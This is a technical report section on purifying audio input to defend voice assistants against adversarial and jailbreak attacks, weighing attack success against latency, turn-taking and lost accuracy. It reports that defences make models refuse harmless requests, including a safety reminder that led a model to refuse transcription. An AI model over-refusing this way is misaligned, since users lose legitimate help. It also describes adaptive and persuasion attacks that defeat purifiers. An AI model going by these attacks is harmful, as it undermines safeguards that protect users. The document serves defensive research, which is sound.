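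The codec's delay may also overlap with the model's existing wait for each frame of speech. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM Is All You Need*, built a full-duplex system that takes in the user's speech in 80-millisecond frames. If the purifying codec's frames start at the same moments as the model's, each purified frame arrives complete and the codec adds only its computing time. Otherwise, the model may have to wait up to another 80 milliseconds.

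Chen and colleagues point out that all the components of such a system together have 80 milliseconds to process each 80 milliseconds of sound. Suppose the model takes 60 milliseconds and a purifier takes 25. Either would be fast enough alone, but running both on a single processor takes 85 milliseconds, so the system falls almost four seconds behind after a minute. Running the purifier on a separate processor solves this but requires more hardware. The purifier also has to run during silences, because the user might speak at any moment, so an operator pays to purify the whole conversation and not just the requests.

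### How long people wait now

People in conversation usually leave about 0.2 seconds between speakers, although the average varies between languages. Voice assistants tend to be slower. *HiThink Turn* (2026) presents a program that decides when a full-duplex system should speak, and reports an average response time of 0.625 seconds for the whole system. The 78-millisecond denoiser would lengthen that by an eighth. Fu and colleagues give typical delay limits of 50 to 150 milliseconds for internet calls and 100 to 200 for live transcription, so the same denoiser would exceed the strictest limit for calls and use up much of the others.

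The delay matters less when the assistant has to do something before it answers, because a user who is already waiting several seconds won't notice another tenth of a second. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a test with 100 recordings of people asking for tasks that required outside software. One real-time model took its turn 96% of the time, with a task latency of 6.89 seconds.

Published response times can hide part of the delay a purifier adds. *Decoupling Turn-Taking from Semantics* (2026) notes that Full-Duplex-Bench, a common test of conversational timing, counts any reply that starts before the marked end of the user's turn as having zero delay. If a model would start its reply 100 milliseconds early and a purifier delays it by 80, the reply still starts 20 milliseconds early, so the benchmark records no change.

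A delay also looks small when compared with the time to a complete answer. In Feng and colleagues' tests, a guard model that screened requests took 0.136 seconds, while the audio-language models averaged 5.4 seconds to finish answering requests that none of them refused. The guard's time is less than 3% of that, but 22% of the 0.625-second response time in *HiThink Turn*. Feng and colleagues did not test real-time or full-duplex systems. A guard can check the original sound while the model prepares its answer, but the model can't start on purified sound until the purifier has produced it.

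### Computing time by method

*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* gives real-time factors for several purifiers on the same GPU. Each figure includes the speaker verifier's running time. The last column below shows the computing time for a four-second request, after subtracting the white-noise figure to remove the verifier's share.

| Purifier | Real-time factor | Added computing time |
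|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.006 | almost none |
| Noise chosen by a small network | 0.014 | 0.03 s |
| Neural codecs | 0.017 to 0.018 | about 0.05 s |
| AudioPure, one diffusion step | 0.050 | 0.18 s |
| AudioPure, steps chosen for each recording | 1.085 | 4.3 s |

It is reasonable to treat white noise as adding no delay, because *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* reports the same factor, 0.007, with and without added noise on a second GPU. On that GPU, one, two and three diffusion steps would add about 0.28, 0.50 and 0.82 seconds to a four-second request. Adding 0.82 seconds would more than double the response time in *HiThink Turn*.

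Other diffusion purifiers may need many more steps. Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, adapted an image generator to purify spectrograms. Its noise schedule has 1,000 steps, and they tried strengths from 20 to 300 steps for both light and strong purification. If each step takes one pass through the network, even the mildest setting needs 20 passes. The model works on squares of 256 by 256 points, each covering about two seconds of sound, so faster hardware could not reduce the delay below about two seconds.

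Kayhan and Yan apply the strong purification only when the light one shifts the deepfake detector's score by an unusual amount, so most harmless recordings reach the detector unaltered. But the system has to run the light purification on every recording before it can decide, which would delay honest users too.

Diffusion is difficult to use live because its passes must run one after another. Diffusion methods for speech usually need more than ten passes, according to *Real-Time Streaming Mel Vocoding with Generative Flow Matching* (2025). With a 20-millisecond hop, ten passes must each take at most 2 milliseconds, but one pass through Fu and colleagues' eight-layer denoiser takes 18 milliseconds.

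*Diffusion Buffer* (Lay, Makarov and Gerkmann, 2025) avoids this by spreading the work over time. The program keeps the most recent frames in a buffer, with the most added noise on the newest frame and progressively less on older ones. It cleans each frame as the frame moves through the buffer, then outputs it. A longer buffer gives better sound but increases the total delay, which was between 0.3 and 1 second. Fu and colleagues list an algorithmic latency of 176 milliseconds for Diffusion Buffer and 32 milliseconds for Stream.FM, another generative denoiser. These programs remove everyday noise, but whether they would also stop an attack is an open question.

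Defences that run the language model several times need more computation than any of the simple purifiers. The patching method that Djanibekov and colleagues tested triples the computation, and the denoiser adds its own time. The delay would probably be closer to double on hardware that can process the original and denoised recordings in parallel, because only the patched run has to wait for the other two.

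Smoothing over many noisy copies multiplies the computation by the number of copies. Since no copy depends on another, a large enough set of GPUs could process them all in about the time it takes to process one, though the operator would still pay for every copy. Combining the results is also harder for an assistant than for a classifier. Kayhan and Yan could average a detector's score over 100 noisy copies, but spoken answers can't be averaged, so the system would have to sort them into types and choose the most common one. It couldn't start speaking until it had enough of each answer to do that.

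### Finding the end of a turn

A purifier can disrupt the timing of a conversation even if it adds no delay. *TASTE2* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a voice activity detector waits for speech to stop, and the language model then judges whether the user has finished. This identifies the end of a turn accurately but slows the reply. It also requires the detector to tell speech from silence.

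Noise added by a purifier can make it harder for a voice assistant to detect the end of a request. In a quiet room, the background might be 40 decibels below the speech. If the purifier adds noise only 15 decibels below the speech, every pause rises to about that level. A simple detector that treats anything within 20 decibels of the speech as talking would then never detect the end of the request, and the assistant would keep waiting. A detector trained on noisy speech should cope better, but the noise can also hide a quiet last syllable, which would make the request seem to end early.

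Live speech also makes it harder to set the noise level. The usual formula scales the noise to the average loudness of the recording, which isn't available until the recording ends. A streaming purifier has to use a fixed level or a running estimate instead. A fixed level is too loud for quiet speakers. A running estimate drops during a long pause, so the purifier may add too little noise when the user, or an attacker, starts again.

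Denoisers tend to cause the opposite error. People often hold their turn with a drawn-out "um", a breath or a word that trails off. If a denoiser removes these along with the background noise, a user who is still thinking sounds finished, and the assistant starts talking over them. A codec at a very low bitrate may distort the pitch, which often falls at the end of a statement and stays level when the speaker means to continue.

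Interruptions leave even less sound to work with. When a user says "no, wait" over the assistant's reply, the assistant has to recognise one or two short words, perhaps mixed with the remains of its own voice. In *HiThink Turn*, letting the program act as soon as it detected an interruption, instead of waiting until it judged that the user wanted a reply, raised its success rate from 89% to 98% and cut its average decision time from 3.4 seconds to 1.3. Early detection depends on the first few words, so a purifier that blurred them could undo much of that gain. A purifier that needed the whole utterance would make interrupting impossible, because the assistant would keep talking until the user stopped speaking.

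Operators could measure these errors with existing tests. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,691 short tests of eight actions, including waiting through a pause, ignoring speech meant for someone else, stopping when interrupted, and carrying on when the listener only murmurs agreement. Dong and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-Realtime-2.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, and scored whether each model acted at the right moment and, separately, whether what it did next made sense. Running the tests with and without a purifier would show whether the purifier makes the assistant interrupt more or respond too late.

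### Defences on a Moshi-style model

*Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) provides the only direct comparison of such defences on a full-duplex model. The agent it tests follows the design of Moshi, an open full-duplex model, and uses a codec like Mimi to turn each 80 milliseconds of the user's speech into eight codebook entries. The attacker knows which defence is in use and adds crafted sound just quiet enough for the speech to mask it.

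Their own defence, PALS, works during training and isn't a purifier. It adds noise in two places. One noise signal goes into the waveform, shaped to stay roughly within what the speech masks, as the attacker's sound does. The other goes into the codec's vectors just before the codec matches them to codebook entries, and it is strongest in the directions in which those vectors normally vary. The training then penalises the model for responding differently to the clean and noisy versions:

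$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{post}} + 4\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, p_{\text{noisy}}\big)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{post}}$ is the ordinary training loss, and the KL divergence measures how much the model's predictions for the noisy version, $p_{\text{noisy}}$, differ from those for the clean one, $p_{\text{clean}}$. After training, the agent runs as usual on unaltered sound, so PALS adds no delay.

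The table shows how often the attacker could force a chosen reply, along with results on harmless speech. The turn-taking score is an F1 from Full-Duplex-Bench.

| Defence | Forced replies | WER | Turn-taking F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 7.4% | 0.71 |
| Demucs denoiser on the input | 53.7% | 7.9% | 0.70 |
| Input smoothing with noise | 28.9% | 9.8% | 0.65 |
| Training with plain Gaussian noise | 41.5% | 8.3% | 0.69 |
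| Training on attacked recordings | 19.4% | 8.9% | 0.69 |
| PALS | 8.3% | 7.7% | 0.70 |

Input smoothing harmed ordinary use the most, adding 2.4 errors per hundred words and lowering the turn-taking score (F1) by 0.06. Demucs and PALS each lowered that score by only 0.01. Shamsaie and Modarressi call the PALS score "unchanged", which is roughly accurate. They give no margin of error, but the first version of Full-Duplex-Bench has 727 recordings. If the F1 behaved like a simple percentage over all of them, the difference between two scores would have a standard error of about 0.024. The drop with input smoothing would then be unlikely to be chance, though a drop of 0.01 easily could be.

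An F1 score also combines different kinds of mistakes. An agent that cuts people off and one that leaves long silences could both score 0.65, though users would probably find the first much more irritating.

The word error rate (WER) is harder to interpret. Shamsaie and Modarressi measured it with Whisper but don't specify whose speech Whisper transcribed. The agent answers aloud, so Whisper probably transcribed the agent's replies. In that case, the WER measures how clearly the agent speaks, not how well it understood the user, and can't be compared with the WERs from Qwen2-Audio's transcripts.

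Shamsaie and Modarressi report no delay in milliseconds for any defence, so the turn-taking scores may not include Demucs's running time. They also don't say how loud the noise in input smoothing was, so we can't tell whether a milder setting would have prevented the turn-taking problems. All the evidence that purifying the input harms turn-taking, and that training with noise mostly avoids this, comes from one study of one model with English conversations between two people. The result for PALS is plausible because training on noisy or compressed speech has also recovered some of the lost accuracy in other systems. PALS training took about five days on 32 GPUs, roughly 1.4 times as long as ordinary training would have.

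A second version of PALS has a mathematical guarantee that small changes to the codec's vectors can't alter the type of reply. The system generates 100 replies, each with fresh noise added to those vectors, to find the most likely type, then another 1,000 to confirm it. The guarantee covers only perturbations about 26 decibels below the limit of audibility, while the attacks in the study ranged from 20 decibels below that limit to the limit itself. If each reply took two seconds to generate, 1,100 of them in sequence would take 37 minutes. Generating them in parallel would cut the wait to a few seconds, but every answer would still need about a thousand times the usual computation.

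## How much purification a deployer can accept

Almost every purifier makes an assistant somewhat worse or slower at ordinary tasks, and stronger settings usually do more harm. An operator who looked only at security could choose very badly. For example, the defence from Djanibekov and colleagues stopped every attack but raised Qwen2-Audio's word error rate (WER) to 86% on easy speech. It is safer to decide first how much worse or slower the assistant can become, then choose the defence that protects best within those limits.

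### The most fragile task sets the limit

Let $A(P,s)$ be the attack success rate with purifier $P$ at strength $s$, $C_k(P,s)$ the benign-task cost on task $k$, and $D(P,s)$ the added delay. The operator chooses a maximum loss $\tau_k$ for each task the product has to perform, and a maximum delay $d$, and then solves

$$\min_{P,\,s}\; A(P,s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_k(P,s) \le \tau_k \ \text{for every required task } k, \quad D(P,s) \le d$$

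Jin and colleagues set up a similar problem for their own defence, but they limit only the average change in output, so a large loss on one task could go unnoticed.

If a purifier's costs all rise with its strength, each task has a highest acceptable strength $s_k$, where its loss reaches $\tau_k$. The delay limit gives another, $s_D$. The purifier can then be no stronger than

$$s_{\max} = \min(s_1, \dots, s_K, s_D)$$

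Only the lowest of these values matters. If emotion recognition fails at a mild setting, it doesn't help that transcription would still work at a much stronger one.

Suppose an operator purifies audio with the neural codec EnCodec, where a lower bitrate means stronger purification. If the assistant only has to answer spoken questions, 3 kbps may be acceptable, since Ivry found that it raised Qwen2-Audio's errors on them by only half a point. Errors on questions about background sounds rose by 5 points, so 3 kbps is too strong if the assistant must also answer those and may lose at most 2 points. If it must also recognise emotion and may lose at most a tenth of its score, even 6 kbps is too strong, because Meng and colleagues measured a 14% loss at that bitrate. But Prescott and colleagues used about 4.5 kbps to undo most of the damage from a faint attack, and a higher bitrate might not do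 so. These results come from different models and classifiers, so the thresholds are rough, but an operator could easily find that no bitrate both stops the attack and meets all the limits.

### Three products with different limits

A dictation tool mainly needs to get the words right. Its operator can ignore the loss of music and emotion, and a user writing a letter may not mind waiting an extra second. But the operator should set a strict limit on word errors, and that limit should hold even for the speakers whose transcription suffers most. With the denoiser Noisereduce, for instance, those would be speakers with dysarthria rather than audiobook narrators. A tool that only transcribes also needs less protection, because it just displays a harmful request as text.

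The operator of an emotion-aware companion can accept an occasional misheard word, since the user will usually correct it, but not a purifier that makes a frightened voice sound calm. The operator therefore needs limits on how much purification degrades emotion recognition and on the loss of sighs, sobs and whispers. The delay limit is also tight, because the companion has to keep up with a conversation. But the companion also needs more protection than a dictation tool, because it answers open-ended requests.

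A speech denoiser is unsuitable at nearly any strength for a sound-recognition aid, which might tell a deaf user that a smoke alarm is ringing. Mild white noise or a high-bitrate codec might be acceptable. The operator should set a specific limit on missed alarms, because a good average over rain, traffic and music could hide them. If the aid can return only the name of a sound from a fixed list, an attacker can't obtain a harmful answer from it, but it could still give a false alarm or miss a real one.

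A general assistant has to meet all of these limits at once. Its operator could use different purification strengths for different functions, but an attacker would then target the function with the weakest purifier. This is safe only if the weakly purified functions can't give harmful answers.

### A worked example

Suppose the operator of an assistant built on Qwen2-Audio will accept 1 extra error per hundred words on clear speech and a drop of 0.3 in the AIR-Bench Chat score. For each defence, the table gives the losses in Djanibekov and colleagues' tests and the attack success rate. The word error rate (WER) is for the easier part of LibriSpeech. Patching, explained below, replaces some of the values computed inside the model.

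| Defence | WER added | Chat score lost | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 79.5% |
| White noise, 5/255 | 4.61 | 0.81 | 2.4% |
| White noise, 15/255 | 12.92 | 1.30 | 1.4% |
| White noise, 25/255 | 25.24 | 1.52 | 4.1% |
| Denoiser | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.8% |
| Patching 10% of the audio encoder | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.1% |
| Patching 20% of the audio encoder | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.1% |
| Patching 5% of the language model | 0.51 | −0.03 | 3.7% |
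| Patching 10% of the language model | 0.90 | −0.06 | 1.5% |
| Patching 20% of the language model | 1.02 | −0.06 | 1.0% |

All three noise levels break both limits. The denoiser and the two encoder settings meet the limit on word error rate but lower the chat score too much. Patching 20% of the language model exceeds the word error rate limit by 0.02 points, or about ten words in the whole test. That leaves patching 5% or 10%, and 10% is the better choice because it let fewer attacks through.

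The best choice depends on the limits. If the operator allowed a drop of 0.4 in the chat score, patching 10% of the encoder would qualify and clearly be the best option, with an attack success rate of 0.1%. Djanibekov and colleagues also patched 5% of the encoder, which lowered the chat score by 0.28 points and left an attack success rate of 0.7%. They give no WER for that setting, but it would probably be no worse than at 10%. If so, patching 5% would meet both of the original limits and be better than every other option.

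A test on about 200 chat questions has a standard error of about 0.2, which is too large to distinguish a loss of 0.28 from one of 0.36. An operator who wants to be 95% confident that the true loss is below 0.3 must add 1.645 standard errors, or 0.33 points, to each measured loss. Only patching in the language model would then pass, and barely. Testing more questions, or comparing the two answers to each question directly, would reduce this margin.

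Stronger noise also added very little protection. Raising the amplitude from 5/255 to 15/255 lowered the attack success rate by 1 point and added 8 errors per hundred words. At 25/255, more attacks succeeded than at 5/255.

### How patching works

A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for each position in the sequence. Activation patching overwrites some of these numbers with values from a cleaner version of the recording. To choose the neurons, Djanibekov and colleagues compare each neuron's activation $A_i$ on a clean recording $x$ with its activation on the attacked version $x+\delta$, and average the difference over the $L$ positions:

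$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{L}\big|A_i(x_n+\delta_n) - A_i(x_n)\big|$$

The method ranks the neurons by $\Delta_i$ and overwrites the top 5%, 10% or 20%. This ranking stopped attacks with fewer replacements than choosing neurons at random. The remaining neurons still process the original recording, so most of the information about music and background sound can get through. In the language model, deleting the sensitive activations worked much worse than replacing them. With 20% deleted, the chat score fell to 5.64 and 9.6% of attacks still succeeded.

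The researchers measured WER and chat scores using replacement values from a denoised copy of the audio, as an operator would have to. They measured protection using values from the real clean recording, to separate the effect of patching from that of the denoiser.

The patching rows in the table therefore combine results from two different systems. Nobody has shown that one system achieves both an attack success rate of 1.5% and a chat score of 6.83. Using clean recordings for both tests wouldn't have helped, because on a harmless input the replacement values would equal the originals, so patching would change nothing. The missing experiment is to patch attacked recordings with values from their denoised copies.

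Such a system would probably still stop many attacks. The denoiser alone stopped 99.2% of them, so the activations from a denoised copy are mostly safe. But patching takes only a tenth of the activations from that copy and the rest from the attacked recording. If traces of the attack remain in the denoised copy's activations for the most sensitive neurons, protection could fall well below 98.5%.

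A delay limit could also rule out patching, which triples the computation. The researchers don't report how many seconds this adds. If the wait is too long for the product, no defence in the table meets all the limits, and the operator has to relax one or protect the assistant another way.

### What the lost quality buys

The benefit of purification depends on the kind of attack. Jin and colleagues tested simple transforms on four audio-language models against six attacks, three acoustic and three that relied on wording. The table averages the results for each group of attacks over the four models. It also includes ALMGuard, the researchers' own defence, and two defensive prompts, which add safety instructions or examples of refusals to the model's text input.

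| Defence | Acoustic attacks | Attacks through wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 32.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 17.6% | 33.2% |
| Smoothing | 25.3% | 31.5% |
| Resampling | 24.6% | 32.0% |
| Safety reminder | 26.1% | 24.4% |
| Examples of refusals | 23.4% | 19.8% |
| ALMGuard | 4.8% | 24.4% |

Adding noise cut the success rate of acoustic attacks by almost two-thirds but did not reduce the success of attacks that rely on wording. For AdvWave, an acoustic attack designed for audio-language models, the average success rate fell from 53.5% to 15.0%. For persuasive spoken requests, it went from 41.2% to 42.9%, a rise that could be due to chance because the test used only 145 such requests. The two prompts, which do not change the audio, worked about as well against acoustic attacks as smoothing and resampling.

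AdvWave's success rate also varies widely between models. With noise, the attack succeeded 0.2% of the time on Lyra-Base, 1.4% on Qwen2.5-Omni and 3.7% on Qwen2-Audio, but 54.8% on LLaMA-Omni, which accounts for nearly all of the remaining 15% average. As with word error rate, an operator can't rely on an attack success rate measured on another model.

An attacker who can choose the method will use whichever works best. On Qwen2.5-Omni without any defence, the best acoustic attack succeeded 30.4% of the time and persuasion 77.9%. Purification can't stop such an attacker, since persuasion is already the better option. On Qwen2-Audio, the best acoustic attack succeeded 86.4% of the time without a defence. Noise reduced the attacker's best success rate to 50.3%, again achieved by persuasion. Stronger noise would not have reduced it further, because acoustic attacks were already less successful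 than persuasion. The strength at which this happens is another upper limit on useful purification, and it may well be lower than the limit set by lost performance on benign tasks.

Purification can even make a model less safe. Peri and colleagues took harmful questions that SpeechGPT, a public speech model, had originally answered safely, and played them again with random noise added. With noise at 30 decibels, SpeechGPT gave a harmful answer to 20.3% of the questions in at least one of three tries, compared with at most 7.3% for the team's own models. Operators should therefore also test the purifier on harmful requests that contain no attack, in case it weakens the model's own refusals.

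### Attackers who know the purifier

Most published success rates come from attacks designed for an undefended model. An attack designed to get past the purifier recovers much of its lost success. On Peri and colleagues' Flan-T5 model, adding noise at 24 decibels cut the attack success rate from 90.9% to 2.5%, but only to 68.2% when the attacker adapted to the defense.

Jin and colleagues found much the same on LLaMA-Omni. AdvWave succeeded 78.1% of the time without a defence. An adaptive version stayed above 70% against noise, smoothing, resampling and both defensive prompts, and it succeeded more often against some transforms, such as smoothing, than against no defence. ALMGuard was the most effective defence, but it lowered the rate by only about 12 points, to 66%. It had cut the rate to 2.9% against attacks that weren't adapted to it.

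The attacker does have to make the crafted sound louder. In Peri and colleagues' test, it was only 10 decibels below the speech. Someone who hides an attack in a video or a broadcast for another person's assistant to pick up therefore risks being heard. This matters much less to someone attacking through their own account, since nobody else is listening. Peri and colleagues also limited the attacker's computing effort, and they expect that an attacker who used more would succeed more often.

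The value of the purifier then depends on how many attackers prepare for it. If a share $a$ of acoustic attackers do, the average success rate against the Flan-T5 model is

$$A = 68.2\,a + 2.5\,(1-a)$$

If one in ten attackers is prepared, this comes to 9.1%, and if half are, it comes to 35%. Both are far below 90.9%, so noise is still useful if it only slightly reduces performance on ordinary tasks.

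Adaptive attackers are a much less clear reason to choose a stronger setting. Peri and colleagues tested adaptive attacks against only one noise level, and Jin and colleagues used one setting for each transform, so we can't tell from their results how quickly adaptive attacks become less successful as purification gets stronger. The harm that stronger purification does to ordinary users, however, is well documented.

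These attackers also had full access to the model. An operator who keeps the model's weights private faces a weaker threat. When Peri and colleagues prepared attacks on one of their models and tried them on another, undefended model, between 0% and 19.5% succeeded, even though the models had similar training. If 10% of attacks succeed without a defence, a purifier can lower that rate by at most 10 points, so the operator should accept a smaller loss in quality.

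### Changing only some frequencies

ALMGuard adds a fixed pattern to the spectrogram of every recording. Jin and colleagues trained the pattern to make the model refuse harmful requests, so it doesn't have to destroy the attack. Adding it to all 128 frequency bands raised Qwen2-Audio's word error rate from 6.85% to 26.85%.

To reduce the damage, the researchers restrict the pattern to bands that matter for refusals but not for transcription. For each band $f$, they measure how strongly a small change affects the model's tendency to refuse, $g_f^{\text{safe}}$, and how strongly it affects Whisper's transcription, $g_f^{\text{words}}$. They then rank the bands by the ratio

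$$r_f = \frac{g_f^{\text{safe}}}{g_f^{\text{words}} + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and alter only the top $k$. The table shows results for Qwen2-Audio. The acoustic attack is a variant of AdvWave.

| Bands altered | WER | Chat score | Acoustic attack | Attack through wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.85% | 6.25 | 80.8% | 45.0% |
| 16 | 7.61% | – | 12.5% | – |
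| 48 | 8.70% | 5.69 | 11.7% | 34.9% |
| All 128 | 26.85% | 5.08 | 12.7% | 27.5% |

The first 48 bands added fewer than 2 errors per hundred words, while the other 80 added 18. Jin and colleagues also trained the pattern without a mask while penalising transcription errors, but this only lowered the word error rate from 26.85% to 24.73%, so the choice of bands accounted for nearly all the improvement.

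The paper recommends altering 48 bands as a balance, but the acoustic attack did about equally badly with 16, 48 and 128. Altering more bands mainly helped against attacks that rely on wording. An operator who wants protection from acoustic attacks alone could use 16 bands, which would add 0.76 errors per hundred words and meet the 1-point limit in the worked example. Altering 48 bands adds 1.85, which exceeds that limit.

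Altering 48 bands lowered the chat score by 0.56. Jin and colleagues call this loss negligible, but it is nearly twice the limit in the worked example and, with 800 questions, unlikely to be due to chance. Qwen2.5-Omni's chat score fell even more, from 7.26 to 6.02. The researchers altered all 128 bands for that model because altering fewer gave poor protection against wording. Noise, smoothing and resampling had hardly changed its chat score.

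They also derive an upper limit on the harm. If the pattern changes each cell of the spectrogram by at most $\epsilon$ over $T$ time slices, the loss on an ordinary task rises by no more than

$$|\Delta \mathcal{L}| \le G\,H\,k\,T\,\epsilon$$

where $H$ limits how strongly the audio encoder reacts to a change in the spectrogram and $G$ how strongly the task loss reacts to a change in the encoder's output. The formula explains why fewer bands and a fainter pattern are safer. It can't tell an operator which $k$ to choose, because nobody can readily calculate $G$ or $H$ for a large model.

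The mask protects only transcription, the one task its creators measured. A frequency band that barely affects transcription may still carry the hiss of a whisper or the ring of a glass. For a companion or a sound-recognition aid, the operator could put the sensitivity of emotion recognition or sound recognition in the ratio's denominator. If the product needs several tasks, the operator could use the most sensitive one in each band.

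An operator could try the same idea with a purifier by adding noise only in bands where ordinary tasks don't need the detail. But a purifier has to disrupt the attack, and an attacker who knew which bands these were could concentrate the crafted sound in the others.

### Purifying only flagged recordings

Another way to reduce the average loss is to run a detector first and purify only suspicious recordings. If the detector flags a share $f$ of harmless recordings, and purification costs $C$ on those recordings, the average cost is $fC$. If it catches a share $q$ of attacks, the attack success rate is

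$$A = q\,A_{\text{purified}} + (1-q)\,A_{\text{unpurified}}$$

Take the mildest white noise from the worked example, which adds 4.6 errors per hundred words and cuts the attack success rate from 79.5% to 2.4%. Suppose a detector flags 5% of harmless recordings and catches 90% of attacks. The average cost falls to 0.23 errors per hundred words, well within the 1-point limit. The attack success rate rises to

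$$0.9 \times 2.4\% + 0.1 \times 79.5\% = 10.1\%$$

Most successful attacks now come from the tenth of attacks that the detector missed. The detector would have to catch about 97% of attacks to bring the rate below 5%.

The WER limit allows a flag rate of up to $1/4.6$, or 22%. The chat limit would allow 37%, since purification lowers the chat score by 0.81 points and the operator accepts a drop of 0.3, so the transcription limit is again the stricter one. These figures assume that flagged recordings are as easy to transcribe as the rest, but a detector may well flag noisy recordings and unusual voices more often. On the harder part of LibriSpeech, the same noise adds 16 errors per hundred words, which lowers the highest acceptable flag rate to about 6%.

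A limit on the average loss also doesn't cap the loss for people whose recordings are flagged. They get the full 4.6 or 16 extra errors, and someone whose voice regularly sets off the detector gets them every day. The operator should limit the loss for flagged users as well as the average across all users.

Still, purifying a flagged request disrupts ordinary use much less than refusing it. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, the detector in this example flags about 550 harmless recordings for every attack it catches. Refusing all those harmless recordings would be unacceptable, but many would still get a correct answer after purification. The detector also adds delay to every request, and an adaptive attacker can try to fool it too.

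### Guards and defensive prompts

Guards and prompts leave the recording intact, so they don't mask consonants or remove doorbell sounds. They harm ordinary use mainly by making the assistant refuse harmless requests. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) calls this kind of loss an "alignment tax". Feng and colleagues measured it on ten models, with a defensive prompt and, separately, with a guard that screens the spoken request.

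| Defence | Harmless requests refused | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 24.5% |
| Guard | 30.7% | 16.5% |
| Defensive prompt | 46.1% | 6.4% |

The prompt reduced attack success more than the guard did, but it also caused far more refusals. Each point of attack success removed came with a similar rise in refusals, 1.7 points for the guard and 1.6 for the prompt. But they stopped different attacks. The guard cut the success rate of requests wrapped in fiction or role-play from 37.6% to 16.2%, but barely changed the rate for attacks that varied the speaker's voice and manner, which went from 45.8% to 44.1%. The prompt cut that second rate to 9.8%.

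Refusal rates on everyday requests should be much lower. The harmless requests came from JailbreakBench, which pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on a similar topic, so many of the harmless ones sound suspicious. People rarely ask a kitchen speaker questions like these. Users can also notice a refusal more easily than a misheard word, and they can rephrase the request.

Prompts can do more harm than refusal rates show. In Jin and colleagues' tests, a safety reminder raised Qwen2-Audio's WER on LibriSpeech from 6.85% to 33.12%, far more than any of the purifiers did. The researchers think the model was refusing to transcribe harmless sentences. Lyra-Base's WER barely changed with the same reminder, and Qwen2.5-Omni's chat score rose from 7.26 to 7.49. A prompt is quick to try, but its effect on ordinary tasks varies between models at least as much as a purifier's does.

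Filtering the model's answers may impair ordinary tasks less than purifying the audio. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared three defensive prompts and two output filters on twelve models. The best prompt lowered the average attack success rate from 53.7% to 34.1%, but it also reduced accuracy on 455 spoken general-knowledge questions by 6.3%. The best filter, LLaMA-Guard, lowered the attack success rate to 35.7% with very little loss of accuracy. However, general-knowledge answers rarely look dangerous, so this test gave the filter few chances to block a harmless one.

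Persuasion still succeeded 82.1% of the time with LLaMA-Guard and 57.2% with the best prompt, compared with 90.4% without a defence. These rates are higher than Jin and colleagues' because Peng and colleagues allowed 40 attempts at each request and counted it as a success if any attempt worked.

With an output filter, a voice assistant also has to either wait for the filter to check its answer before speaking or start speaking and risk having to stop mid-sentence.

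A mild purifier with an output filter may be better than a strong purifier alone, because purifiers mostly stop acoustic attacks, while filters can catch harmful answers however the attacker obtained them. The losses from the purifier and the filter would add up, so the operator has to test the combination against the same limits. Training the model to resist attacks, as PALS does, leaves the user's recording unaltered but requires access to the model's weights and a lot of computation.

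### Noise reduction in a commercial voice service

Developers using a commercial voice model may already have a setting that works like purification strength. OpenAI's Realtime API, a service for building voice assistants, offers noise reduction that filters the user's audio before it reaches the speech detector or the model. Developers choose one version for close microphones, such as headsets, or another for distant ones, such as those in laptops and conference rooms. The strength runs from 0 to 1, and higher values suppress more noise.

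OpenAI's *server events* reference lists the filter as off by default. If a developer turns it on without changing the strength, it runs at 1, the maximum, which is a risky default for an app that has to recognise music or background sounds.

OpenAI presents the filter as a way to improve the model's perception and turn detection, and does not claim it stops attacks. Spectral gating stopped nearly all the attacks on Qwen2-Audio, but that result may not hold for a different filter and model. Strong suppression could also remove the quiet "um" that makes the service's more advanced turn detector wait longer.

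A developer who purifies audio by adding noise before sending it to the service should probably leave the filter off. Filtering the added noise may cause more transcription errors than leaving it in, as happened with MetricGAN+.

Developers can check how purification affects their own users' speech. OpenAI lets them retrieve a user's audio after noise reduction. They could run a set of harmless recordings through the filter at several strengths, listen for missing words and sounds, and compare the assistant's answers with those it gives when the filter is off. They could then see how much each strength worsens performance on ordinary tasks in their own product and determine the highest strength they can accept.
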